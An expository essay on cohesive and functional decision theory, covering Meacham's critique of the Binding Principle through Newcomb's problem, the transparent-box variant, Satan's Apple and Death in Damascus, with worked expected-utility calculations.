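# Cohesive decision theory and functional decision theory: acting as one would have bound oneself to act

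## Decision theories, Newcomb's problem and the ability to bind oneself

Under cohesive decision theory, an agent chooses the act she would have committed herself to at the start if she could have, even if she never made that commitment. Christopher Meacham (2010) set out this rule in *Binding and Its Consequences*, while discussing whether a decision theory that leads people to disaster can be excused because they had no way to bind themselves. Under the closely related functional decision theory, an agent chooses the best output of her decision procedure. Its proponents, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), list Meacham in *Functional Decision Theory* among those who had explored similar ideas earlier. Both rules depart from standard decision theory, which has two main versions. The case for departing from it starts with problems in which one or both versions seem to do badly.

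### Expected utility and its two versions

Standard decision theory describes an agent by her credences and her utilities. Credences are her degrees of belief in the ways the world might be, expressed as probabilities. Utilities are numbers that measure how much she values each of those ways. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is if she performs the act. On the standard view, a rational agent performs an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any alternative.

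The words "if she performs the act" matter because an act can change the probabilities of its outcomes. A student might reason that she will either pass or fail her exam, and that either way she will have had more fun by not studying. She overlooks the fact that studying changes her chances of passing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns numbers to this case. If she studies, passing has a utility of 1 and failing a utility of −8; if she doesn't, the utilities are 5 and −2. If she is 90% confident of passing with study and 20% confident without it, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying has one of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

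Meacham writes the general formula like this:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

The sum runs over every possible world w, where a world is one complete way things might be. Here u(w) is the agent's utility for w, and cr(w : a) is her credence in w on the supposition that she does a. The colon is a placeholder for a kind of supposition, and the two standard theories use different kinds.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each possible outcome by its ordinary conditional probability given the act. The agent treats the act as news. She discards every world in which she does something else and scales up her credences in the remaining worlds so that they add up to 1.

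Causal decision theory (CDT) uses a procedure called imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced. The agent keeps all her credence, but moves the credence of each world in which she does not do a to the closest world in which she does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, causal relations between acts and states determine where the credence goes, so the closest world is roughly the one that differs only in the act and in what the act would bring about. If the act's result is a matter of chance, there may be no single closest world. The agent can then spread the credence over several worlds according to the act's tendency to bring about each of them, which is how *Decision and foreknowledge* interprets an imaging function. CDT has other formulations, but they all make the same recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold.

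An example from Yudkowsky and Soares illustrates the difference. A woman may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Someone who learned that she took the $1 would guess that she had a good reason, perhaps that a man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. This conditional reasoning makes the $1 bill look attractive. But if we suppose instead that she took the $1 with the world otherwise as it is, she would be $99 poorer than if she took the $100. In most decisions the two ways of supposing lead to the same choice, because an act is usually evidence only for the things it causes.

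### Newcomb's problem

The two theories recommend different choices in a problem that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, while box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in B if it predicted one-boxing and left B empty if it predicted two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now will change what is in B.

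Suppose the agent is undecided, with a credence of one half in each choice, and trusts the predictor to be right 99% of the time whichever choice she makes. There are four kinds of world. The last two columns give her credences under each of the two ways of supposing that she takes B alone.

| World | Credence at the start | Conditional on one-boxing (EDT) | Imaged on one-boxing (CDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
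| Million in B, she takes B alone | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| B empty, she takes B alone | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Million in B, she takes both | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| B empty, she takes both | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning makes her nearly certain that the million is there. Imaging leaves her credence in the million at one half, because it moves credence only between worlds with the same contents in B.

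If utility is proportional to money, the evidential value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, and that of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes only B. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

For an undecided agent, the causal values are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. More generally, if p is her credence that B contains the million, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. An agent who follows CDT therefore takes both boxes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the appeal of this choice with a friend who has seen inside B and wants you to get as much money as possible. She will advise you to take both boxes whether B is empty or full. You know her advice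 without hearing it, so it seems you should follow it.

Some evidential theorists reject the one-boxing verdict. Ellery Eells argued that the agent's beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the prediction. If she already knows those beliefs and desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, and EDT favours two-boxing too. Critics reply that agents do not always know their own minds this well. Meacham uses the standard version of EDT, on which the choice remains evidence about the prediction and the agent takes one box.

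### The same problem with both boxes transparent

In a variant that Meacham takes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, box B is transparent too, so the agent sees what is in it before she chooses. This case has to be set up carefully, because an agent who can see the contents can try to make the predictor wrong. No prediction could be correct for someone who would take both boxes on seeing the million but only B on seeing it empty, so Meacham bars such people from playing. Either prediction would be correct for someone who would do the opposite, and in that case Meacham assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves B empty.

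Yudkowsky and Soares avoid both complications by basing the prediction on a single situation. Their predictor fills B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. No agent has to be excluded. An agent who would take only B when it is full, and both boxes when B is empty, will usually find the million in B.

Agents who follow either standard theory take both boxes in each version, so the choice of version makes no difference to them. The causal reasoning is the same as before, but the evidential reasoning has changed, because the advantage of one-boxing depended entirely on the agent's uncertainty about B. Once she has seen the million, her credence that it is there is 1, whether she conditions on taking one box or two, so she is comparing $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. If she sees that the box is empty, she is comparing nothing with $1,000.

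Because the predictor can foresee this, agents who follow EDT or CDT will nearly always find B empty and leave with $1,000, while agents who would take only B no matter what they saw will nearly always leave with $1,000,000.

The case is especially awkward for EDT because the agent can foresee what she will do if she looks. Before she looks, she values a settled policy of taking B alone at $990,000 and a settled policy of taking both at $11,000, as in the opaque version. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would pay for a blindfold. Yet if she does look, she takes both boxes, even though her goals have not changed, she has made no mistake about the facts, and she has only learned what is in B.

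### Decision trees and comprehensive strategies

Saying exactly what such an agent would like to commit herself to requires a way to describe whole courses of action. Meacham builds one from three definitions.

A decision problem consists of an agent's current credences, her current utilities and the set of acts available to her. Since credences are part of the problem, an agent who sees a million dollars in B faces a different decision problem from one who sees that B is empty, even though both can take the same boxes.

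A comprehensive strategy is a function that assigns an available act to every decision problem, including those the agent will never face. For the two transparent boxes, strategies fall into four groups: take B alone whatever you see, take both whatever you see, take B alone only if it is full, and take B alone only if it is empty. A strategy can prescribe different acts after different observations, so an agent can commit to one without ignoring what it learns.

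A decision tree represents a sequence of choices. It starts from a single node and branches along arrows that lead away from it. Each node has a decision problem, with one arrow leaving the node for each available act. Choosing an act means following its arrow, either to another decision or to an end node, where no choices remain. The structure has to be a tree because an agent's early acts can change the choices she faces later. For convenience, Meacham also builds the actual outcome of each act into the tree, even when that outcome is a matter of chance.

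### Two things "binding" might mean

The term "binding" comes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, where it means irrevocably committing oneself to a future course of action. The old example is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he expects the Sirens to distort what he wants. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a less familiar kind of case, in which the agent's values stay the same and she remains perfectly rational throughout, but being able to bind herself would still save her from disaster. The evidential agent on her way to the transparent boxes is in much the same position.

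Meacham distinguishes two ways to understand the ability to bind oneself. On the first, the agent has extra acts at each node of her decision tree: besides the ordinary acts, there is one binding act for every comprehensive strategy. Choosing a binding act takes her straight to the end node that following its strategy from there would have led to, and the outcome is the same in all respects that matter. Meacham calls the enlarged tree the "binding closure" of the original, and an agent can bind herself in this sense if she is in such a tree. One can also add acts that bind her on only some later decisions.

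Alternatively, the ability to bind oneself could be a matter of willpower. The agent then has the same acts available as anyone else, but she always does what she plans to do.

Willpower does not help someone who follows standard decision theory. Suppose the evidential agent resolves to take B alone, and then stands before a full box. By her own theory, taking both boxes is now worth $1,000 more. If she keeps her resolution, she is no longer following the theory. If instead she plans only what the theory will recommend when the time comes, she plans to take both boxes, as she would have done without willpower. Arntzenius and colleagues make a similar point about plans that an agent remains free to revise, which she will have compelling reason to abandon when the time comes.

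Binding does help if it gives the agent extra acts. Before she sees the boxes, she can compare binding herself to take B alone, worth $990,000, with binding herself to take both, worth $11,000, and standard EDT recommends the first. Once bound, she has no later decision in which she could depart from the theory. Meacham infers that Arntzenius and colleagues must mean binding in this sense, because they hold that agents who follow decision theory do better when they can bind themselves, and that claim is false on the willpower reading.

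It is not always easy to tell an extra act from a fact about character. Meacham grants that one might describe a strong-willed person's decision to follow a plan as a single act that leads directly to the plan's outcome, in which case she has an extra act. Arntzenius and colleagues give, as an example of binding, forming a plan and causing oneself to become someone who will follow it unreflectively. This seems to belong with the extra acts, though it sounds like a fact about character, because the person who results does not stop in front of the boxes to weigh them up again. The distinction depends on whether a later choice remains for the theory to judge, and it matters little whether physical restraint or habit has removed that choice.

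Binding also has to come early enough, and how early depends on the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that both causal and evidential agents would commit themselves to one-boxing if they had advance notice of the transparent problem. But the causal agent has reason to commit only if doing so can influence the prediction. Meacham imagines a predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. No binding act can then affect what is in B, so the causal agent still takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The evidential agent still binds herself to taking only B, because the binding is good evidence of a favourable prediction. She loses that reason only if she already knows what B contains. If that knowledge were somehow part of her initial credences, there would be no earlier point at which she could have wished to bind herself, and she too would take both boxes.

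## Why Meacham rejects the excuse that agents could not bind themselves

An evidential agent who could bind herself before looking into the transparent boxes would nearly always leave with the million. If she cannot, she usually gets $1,000, and a defender of EDT might blame this on the missing option rather than on the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues, who accept causal decision theory, offer this kind of excuse for standard decision theory. In their view, rational people who cannot bind themselves are open to exploitation in some situations, and suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

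Meacham generalises the excuse into what he calls the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues do not state the principle in this form, but they confirmed to him that it captures their position. Without a restriction, the principle would excuse a rule that people should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they can't, because the rule's terrible advice applies only to people who cannot bind themselves. Nobody would accept that excuse, so Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's current credences, her current utilities and the acts available to her.

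### Satan's Apple

The main case comes from Arntzenius and colleagues, and Meacham adds the numbers. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on). He offers Eve the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later and the third 15 seconds after that, so that he has offered her every piece by the end of two minutes. Eating a piece gives her utility equal to its size. She stays in the Garden of Eden if she accepts only finitely many pieces, but if she accepts infinitely many she loses her place there, which lowers her utility by 10 units.

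When Eve decides whether to take the first piece, she doesn't know how many of the others she will take, but it makes no difference. If she will take infinitely many of them, she will lose the Garden whatever she does now, and taking the first piece gains her 1/2. If she will take finitely many, one more still leaves a finite number, so she keeps the Garden and again gains 1/2. She therefore takes the first piece. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, with a gain of 1/4 for the second and 1/2ⁿ for the nth, so she takes them all.

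| Pieces Eve takes | Utility of the apple | Cost of expulsion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The first ten | about 0.999 | 0 | about 0.999 |
| All of them | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Eve ends up at −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything or almost 1 by stopping late. She knows from the start that this will happen.

The reasoning depends on how Eve's choices are related. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that if Eve thought taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse all the rest, she should refuse it. For CDT, it is enough to assume that no choice influences any other. For EDT, we must also assume that no choice is evidence about any other. Meacham stipulates both, but the second assumption is less natural, because if Eve takes one piece for a reason that applies equally to the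 next, she has presumably learned something about what she will do next, so Satan's Apple is a cleaner problem for CDT than for EDT.

Eve is safe in either case if she can bind herself. At the first offer she could commit herself to, say, the first million pieces and no others. She would then be comparing whole courses of action, none of which is best, because one more piece always improves on any finite number. Meacham therefore lets the theory permit any option that comes close enough to a limit that no option reaches, which here is 1. But the binding has to be perfect, a point Arntzenius and colleagues credit to Jamie Dreier. If she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece anyway, then over infinitely many offers she would take infinitely many pieces, and so be ruined, with probability 1.

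An ordinary plan to stop after a million pieces doesn't help Eve, because the next piece will still be worth taking when it comes. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if Eve cannot bind herself and her choices do not influence one another, rationality requires her to take every piece and lose the Garden.

To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an infinite series of advisors in separate cubicles, who care only about her interests and each decide about one piece. Advisor 37 cannot affect what the others say, and whatever they say, Eve does better if this advisor tells her to take piece 37. The same is true of every other advisor, so none of them has made a mistake, yet Eve loses the Garden. Arntzenius and colleagues also deny that a sequence of rational choices could be irrational as a whole. They argue that people face decisions one at a time, and that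 a norm for whole sequences would not motivate anyone.

### The walker between Damascus and Aleppo

Binding would remove another difficulty for CDT, which arises in Death in Damascus, a case from Gibbard and Harper. A man in Damascus knows that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. Death's appointment book lists a city, based on a highly reliable prediction, made weeks ago, of where he will be. The man will die if and only if he is in that city. He can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo.

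Let survival have a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and let q be his credence that the book says Aleppo. CDT then values going to Aleppo at 1 − q and staying in Damascus at q. As he becomes more confident that he will go to Aleppo, he also becomes more confident that Death predicted it, so q rises above one half and Damascus looks better. If he then leans towards Damascus, q falls and Aleppo looks better. Settling on either act makes the other look better, which is called decision instability. EDT avoids the problem because it values each city on the supposition that he goes there. Both values are close to zero, and he may go to either.

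Gibbard and Harper thought that the strangeness lay in the man's situation and not in CDT. Meacham has some sympathy with this, since the man will still go to one city or the other. Armendt (2019) defends CDT more fully in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. He treats deliberation as a process in which the man revises his credences as he notices which way he is leaning. Under plausible assumptions, the process settles where q is one half, so the two acts are tied and the man picks one. On this account, CDT's advice is right at every stage, because a rational choice must use all the relevant beliefs the man has when he makes it.

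Armendt draws here on Brian Skyrms's models of deliberation. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds such a model implausible when someone can predict the outcome of the chancy process that leads from indecision to an act, as in Death in Damascus.

In the more serious version, which Meacham takes from Reed Richter, the man decides again after each step which way to go. He stands halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left before nightfall. He is tired, hungry and thirsty. If he is still outside after dark, jackals will eat him, which is a worse way to die than meeting Death in a city.

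Suppose he sets off towards Aleppo. As he gets closer, he becomes more confident that he will end up there, and so more confident that Death is waiting there. Eventually Damascus looks better and he turns round, but then the same thing happens in the other direction. He goes back and forth until he has only just enough time to reach the nearer city. Then his fear of jackals outweighs everything else. He has spent four extra hours in the desert for nothing, and he could have foreseen it. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk straight there.

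CDT does not obviously lead to this, because a man who expects to turn round has little reason to treat a few steps towards Aleppo as a sign that he will end up there. Meacham avoids this problem by supposing that after every step the man might involuntarily take more steps at random, so being nearer to Aleppo makes him more likely to finish there. The case then seems to work, although it is more contrived. Armendt's equilibrium doesn't clearly remove the difficulty, because although a tie allows the man to step in either direction, the step gives him new evidence against continuing the same way.

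### Rules that recommend themselves

Cases like these also bear on a more general test that Meacham takes from Skyrms, which is whether a decision rule would recommend itself to someone choosing which rule to follow. Meacham makes the test exact by using the rule to rank all comprehensive strategies from a fixed perspective, meaning a set of credences and a set of utilities. The rule is self-recommending from that perspective if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest.

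No sensible rule passes from every perspective, and Meacham excuses three kinds of failure:

- The agent expects to lose information. She knows that a coin landed heads but will have forgotten it by the time she can bet. EDT may now prefer the strategy of always betting on heads to the strategy of following EDT, because she will be following EDT with worse credences.
- The agent expects her values to change. Someone who now cares only about happiness, but will later care only about money, has reason to prefer a strategy that goes on promoting happiness.
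- The agent expects to believe that she might break the rule. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere of a bar but thinks she would start drinking if she went. EDT tells her to stay at home. Yet it ranks the strategy of going and not drinking above the strategy of staying at home, because the value of a strategy is calculated on the supposition that she sticks to it.

None of these cases suggests a flaw in the rule's advice, even though the rule favors another strategy. Meacham therefore restricts the test to agents who expect to update their credences by conditioning on what they learn, to keep the same utilities, and to follow the rule with near certainty.

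Both standard theories still fail. Before an evidential agent looks into the transparent boxes, EDT ranks taking only B, whatever she sees, far above what she will actually do. In Satan's Apple, CDT values its followers' strategy at −9 and the strategy of taking the first 100 pieces at just under 1.

Agents who can bind themselves would adopt the better strategy in each case, so the Binding Principle would excuse both failures. It would also excuse Eve's expulsion and the walker's wasted hours, and it would defend EDT against cases where its followers end up poor. It would not help CDT when the Newcomb prediction precedes the agent's birth, because binding makes no difference to a causal agent then.

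### The parallel with mixed acts

Meacham argues against the Binding Principle by comparing it with an older defence of CDT. William Harper observed that decision instability tends to disappear if agents can perform mixed acts, which leave the choice between ordinary acts to chance, for instance by tossing a coin. If the man in Damascus chooses his city by tossing a fair coin, and Death cannot predict how it will land, he has no reason to expect Death in one city more than the other, and deciding to toss the coin does not make him wish he had decided otherwise.

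People often lack a suitable randomising device, so one cannot use this observation by claiming that mixed acts are always available. Restricting decision theory to agents who have mixed acts would leave the rest of us without guidance. The remaining option is what Meacham calls the Mixed Acts Principle: if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents without mixed acts, those results are no reason to reject it.

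He objects that this changes the case. The original man has two options, while the man with mixed acts has infinitely many, one for every way of dividing the probability between the cities. The original man is also almost certain to die, while a man with a coin that Death cannot predict has a 50% chance of surviving. Such a coin would be good to have, but so would omniscience, and nobody thinks a theory may give bad advice to everyone who isn't omniscient. Armendt, although he defends CDT, similarly warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options and then solving the new problem. He adds that forbidding mixed acts is itself a restrictive condition.

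The argument against the Binding Principle has the same structure. It assumes that a counterintuitive verdict counts against a decision rule, other things being equal. Giving Eve the power to bind herself adds to her available acts, and since those acts are part of the decision problem, she now faces a different problem. How a rule performs in that problem is irrelevant to how it performs in the original. CDT's verdict when Eve can't bind herself is therefore not excused by its giving a good verdict when she can.

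A defender of the principle will probably reply that Eve's inability to bind herself is relevant, since her disaster goes away if we give her binding acts. We often identify causes this way, by changing one thing and seeing whether the outcome goes away, and the comparison does show that her inability contributed to the disaster. But the disaster also goes away if we keep her options the same and change her decision rule, so the theory is still partly to blame.

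### What "ought implies can" protects

Meacham thinks the Binding Principle may seem appealing because of a weaker claim, which is based on the idea that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. The weaker claim is that if no decision rule can avoid a counterintuitive result without binding, then failing to do so is not a fault in any particular rule. He accepts this claim and the corresponding one about mixed acts.

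Such a claim can excuse CDT for the man's death in the original Death in Damascus. Without mixed acts, every rule sends him to one of the two cities, and he will almost certainly die in either. But the claim doesn't excuse CDT's decision instability, because EDT avoids instability with only the two ordinary acts.

Eve's expulsion is also avoidable. She can refuse at every offer, and a rule that told her to take the first 100 pieces and refuse the rest would keep her in the Garden without any binding. The weaker claim saves standard theory only if every possible rule leads her to disaster, so a single exception defeats the defence. Meacham's exception is the cohesive rule, which has her act as she would have bound herself to act at the start and allows her to stop after finitely many pieces. He also cites related rules from Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen. *Characterising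 Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), which uses causal diagrams to compare decision theories, makes the same general point, that an agent with no opportunity to precommit can get exactly the same outcomes by acting as it would ideally have precommitted to act.

One might reply that it is easy to invent a rule that avoids a particular disaster, such as "never accept fruit from Satan", and that the existence of a silly rule is hardly an objection to a serious one. The weaker claim could be revised to say that a result is excusable if no otherwise plausible rule avoids it. Meacham's argument would then depend on whether the cohesive rule is plausible in general, not just on whether it keeps Eve in the Garden.

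### Replies on behalf of standard theory

Eve would stay in the Garden if every advisor in the cubicles followed the rule of approving only the first 100 pieces, so the example doesn't quite show that her disaster was unavoidable. It does show that no single advisor can keep her there. Under the rule, Advisor 101 would tell her to give up a piece of apple, and given what the others say, she would gain nothing by refusing it. A defender of standard theory can say that this advice is counterintuitive too. The dispute is then over whether to judge a rule by what happens when someone follows it throughout, or to judge each choice by the difference it makes.

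DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, gives a principled reason for judging each choice separately. He relies on Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, on which all the basic requirements of rationality concern what a person believes, wants and does at one time. On this view, decision theory should treat your earlier and later selves as different decision-makers, who may need to coordinate as two people would. Someone who has just seen a million dollars in box B is choosing only what to do now, not a sequence of acts, and she is certain what the box contains. Her earlier intention to take one box doesn't oblige her to do so, just as your endorsement of a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. If her earlier self wanted a different choice, the fault was that she couldn't bind her later self.

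This is close to the Binding Principle but has better support. It does not depend on what would happen if the agent had more options. On this view, no one chose the disastrous sequence, so there is no irrational choice to explain. It also weakens the test of self-recommendation, because an earlier self's ranking of strategies would have no authority over a later self who knows more. DiGiovanni grants that the earlier self should bind the later one if she can, and that it might even be reasonable for her to convince herself beforehand that one-boxing is rational. He doubts that an intention alone would be enough. People do get themselves to the gym, but by the time they arrive, momentum and the hope of getting fit have made exercising more attractive than going home. It is harder to imagine a similar change in front of two open boxes.

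The reply fits the transparent boxes better than it fits Satan's Apple. Eve learns nothing between offers that would change her later selves' view of the apple or the penalty. Her selves agree about the facts and want the same things, yet they still ruin one another. The time-slice view also has implications well beyond these unusual cases. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* describes someone who trades a banana for an apple, then trades back and ends up worse off. Something seems to have gone wrong, but it is not obvious which requirement of rationality at a single moment the person broke. The paper finds compelling reasons on both sides.

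Meacham concludes only that Satan's Apple, the walker and the failures of self-recommendation count against standard decision theory, and that some version of it may still be the best theory overall. Rules that avoid these problems have drawbacks too. The evidential version of the cohesive rule requires you to leave $1,000 behind when you face two transparent boxes. Cohesive rules also require the alcoholic to go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she believes she will probably drink once there.

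## The cohesive rule: choose the act that the best overall strategy prescribes

Standard decision theory scores the acts available now, using the agent's current credences and utilities. The cohesive rule scores comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem, and it uses the credences and utilities the agent started with. Meacham defines the cohesive expected utility of a strategy like this:

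CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

CS is the proposition that the agent will follow a particular comprehensive strategy. The sum runs over the possible worlds w₁, w₂ and so on. Her initial utility for a world wᵢ is iu(wᵢ), and ic(wᵢ : CS) is her initial credence in that world on the supposition that she follows the strategy. "Initial" can be understood in several ways, but for the examples in this section it is enough to think of what she believed before the story began.

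The rule then picks out an act in five steps:

1. List the comprehensive strategies.
2. Calculate the cohesive expected utility of each.
3. Take one with the highest score.
4. Find the agent's present decision problem among the problems the strategy covers.
5. Perform the act that the strategy assigns to that problem.

Meacham understands decision theory as an account of which acts people ought to perform, not of how they ought to reason. The steps therefore only have to define the right act, so it doesn't matter that nobody could list every strategy. The agent also doesn't need willpower, foresight or an earlier resolution. Someone who had never heard of predictors until today can still do what the best strategy prescribes for today. In simple cases, we can just compare strategies that differ only in what they prescribe for the problem at hand, since everything else they prescribe adds the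 same amount to each score.

As in the standard formula, the colon does not specify the kind of supposition. In the evidential version, the agent conditions her initial credences on CS, and in the causal version, she images them on CS.

### How the rule takes evidence into account

According to Meacham, someone who relies on her initial credences can still take account of what she has learned since. A strategy assigns an act to each decision problem, and her current credences are part of the problem, so the strategy can prescribe different acts depending on what she has found out.

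For example, a woman deciding whether to carry an umbrella initially thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and she expects the forecast to be right 90% of the time whether or not it rains. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 8 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains.

| Strategy | Score |
|---|---|
| Always carry the umbrella | 8 |
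| Never carry it | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 |
| Carry it only after a forecast of rain | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5 |
| Carry it only after a dry forecast | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.5 |

The best strategy is to follow the forecast. Standard theory recommends the same acts. After a forecast of rain, carrying the umbrella is worth 8 and leaving it is worth 1, while after a dry forecast leaving it is worth 9. The two approaches agree because each strategy's score splits into one part for each forecast. What she would do after hearing one forecast doesn't affect how likely she is to hear it or what happens after the other. She can therefore find the best strategy by choosing the best act for each forecast separately, as she would under standard theory.

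This breaks down when the agent's chance of making an observation depends on how she would respond to it. In the transparent boxes case, for example, the predictor decides whether to fill box B by predicting what the agent would do on seeing it full.

Several people have asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences and not by her current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising standard expected utility, the questioners are assuming that standard theory is right. If it means following the cohesive rule, the agent is already doing what is reasonable given her current credences. He thinks the rule is justified because it gives intuitively correct advice. This makes the rule depend heavily on its verdicts in particular cases, some of which are hard to accept. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the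 best action*, defends a related rule for choosing policies but finds the use of initial credences hard to motivate.

### Leaving a visible $1,000 behind

Suppose the predictor in the transparent boxes case is right 99% of the time. The evidential version of the rule then assigns $990,000 to taking B alone whatever the agent sees, and $11,000 to taking both boxes whatever she sees. An evidential agent gives these policies the same values before she looks. The scores of the other two strategies depend on the exact rules of the game.

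| Strategy | Meacham's version | Yudkowsky and Soares's version |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone whatever you see | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both whatever you see | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Take B alone if it is full, both if it is empty | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both if B is full, B alone if it is empty | cannot play | $10,010 |

The strategy of taking B alone when it is full and both boxes when it is empty earns $1,000 in Meacham's version, because the predictor is stingy. In the other version, this strategy has a slightly higher expected payoff than the others, 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, because the agent still gets $1,000 when the predictor has left B empty by mistake.

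In both versions, the best strategy has the agent take B alone when it is full. A cohesive agent who sees the million and the $1,000 must therefore leave the $1,000, although she knows she could take both. The rule forbids taking both because a strategy of doing so does badly when judged from the starting point, before she knows what she will see.

Meacham's version has an even stranger result when the predictor makes a mistake. About once in 100 games, a cohesive agent will find B empty. The best strategy still prescribes taking B alone, so she gets nothing when she could have had $1,000. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she then takes both boxes.

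The causal version of the rule can prescribe a different act. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent's birth, imaging on a strategy cannot change the agent's initial credence that B is full, so taking both boxes scores $1,000 more than taking B alone. The causal cohesive agent therefore takes both, as would a causal agent who could bind herself.

The causal version can more easily favour one-boxing if the predictor examined an early state of the agent that also guides her later choices. Barnett, who thinks agents should compare policies by their causal effects, develops this idea by identifying a policy with the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. The policy can then cause both the prediction in Newcomb's problem and the placing of the million in the box.

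### Satan's Apple: permission to stop

Satan's Apple is easier to score because supposing that Eve follows a strategy settles all her choices at once. It no longer matters whether one choice influences another or is evidence about it. If she accepts the first n pieces and refuses the rest, she keeps the Garden, and the strategy scores

1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

Stopping after three pieces, for example, scores 0.875. Accepting every piece still scores −9, and accepting infinitely many while skipping some is even worse.

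Arntzenius and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning when Eve decides about all the pieces in a single choice. Taking any given piece is then better than leaving it, whatever she does about the others, but they deny that she must therefore take them all. Instead, she should take some very large finite number. They think the case is different when she decides about one piece at a time and cannot bind herself. The cohesive rule in effect has her treat the series of offers as a single choice.

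For this to work, Eve must compare whole strategies. Barnett's rule compares policies only by what they prescribe for the problem the agent now faces, so it would seem to lead Eve to ruin again. At the first offer, a policy of accepting the piece gains her 1/2 whatever she does about the rest, and the same reasoning would apply to every later offer.

But the cohesive rule has its own difficulty here, because one more piece always raises the score. That means no strategy is best, so the third step of the procedure has nothing to select.

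When no option is best, Meacham allows the agent to choose one that is good enough, which is a form of satisficing. He states this clause for acts in standard theory, but we also need it for strategies under the cohesive rule. If the options' values have a least upper bound (the smallest number that none of them exceeds), the agent may choose any option within 1/10ᵏ of a unit of that bound, for some large k. If the values have no upper bound, she may choose any option worth at least 10ᵏ units.

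If k is 6, Eve's strategy has to score at least 0.999999. Stopping after 19 pieces falls just short, but stopping after 20 is enough. The threshold is arbitrary, since nothing about the apple makes 6 a better choice than 60. Meacham notes that one could instead rank the options as better and worse without saying which to choose. He prefers satisficing because it lets him keep talking about what an agent ought to do.

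The clause permits Eve to stop but does not require her to. Meacham acknowledges this in a footnote, where he claims only that his rules do not require acts that lead to disaster. Many strategies pass the threshold, and the rule requires only that each act fit one of them. When Satan offers the millionth piece, Eve may take it because stopping after two million is an acceptable strategy. When she reaches two million, she may continue because stopping after three million is also acceptable. She could accept every offer in this way, even though no acceptable strategy includes accepting them all.

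So standard theory requires Eve to ruin herself, while the cohesive rule only allows it. The cohesive rule would forbid this only if it held her to one strategy throughout, as planning theories do once she has made a plan to stop.

To stop partway, Eve must also keep count. A strategy can prescribe accepting one piece and refusing another only if the two offers are different decision problems. Normally they are, because she knows which piece Satan is offering. If she lost count and every offer looked the same to her, any strategy would have to treat them all alike. Refusing everything would score 0 and accepting everything −9, so the rule would require her to refuse.

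The rule helps the walker between Damascus and Aleppo in a similar way. On the causal version, his choice depends on his initial credence that Death's book lists Aleppo, which doesn't change as he walks. If that credence is above one half, going to Damascus scores higher at the start and after every step, so he goes straight there, apart from his involuntary steps. If it is exactly one half, the two cities tie, and the rule permits him to go straight to either. But it also seems to permit him to take a few steps towards Aleppo, following one best strategy, and then a few towards Damascus, following another.

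### Using current values

A defender of standard theory might object that CoEU is not the kind of rule that the restricted Binding Principle covers. Two people who now have the same credences, utilities and available acts may have started out with different beliefs or values, and CoEU may then advise them differently. Meacham shows that a rule of the restricted kind can also keep Eve from disaster, by giving another formula:

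CoEU2(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

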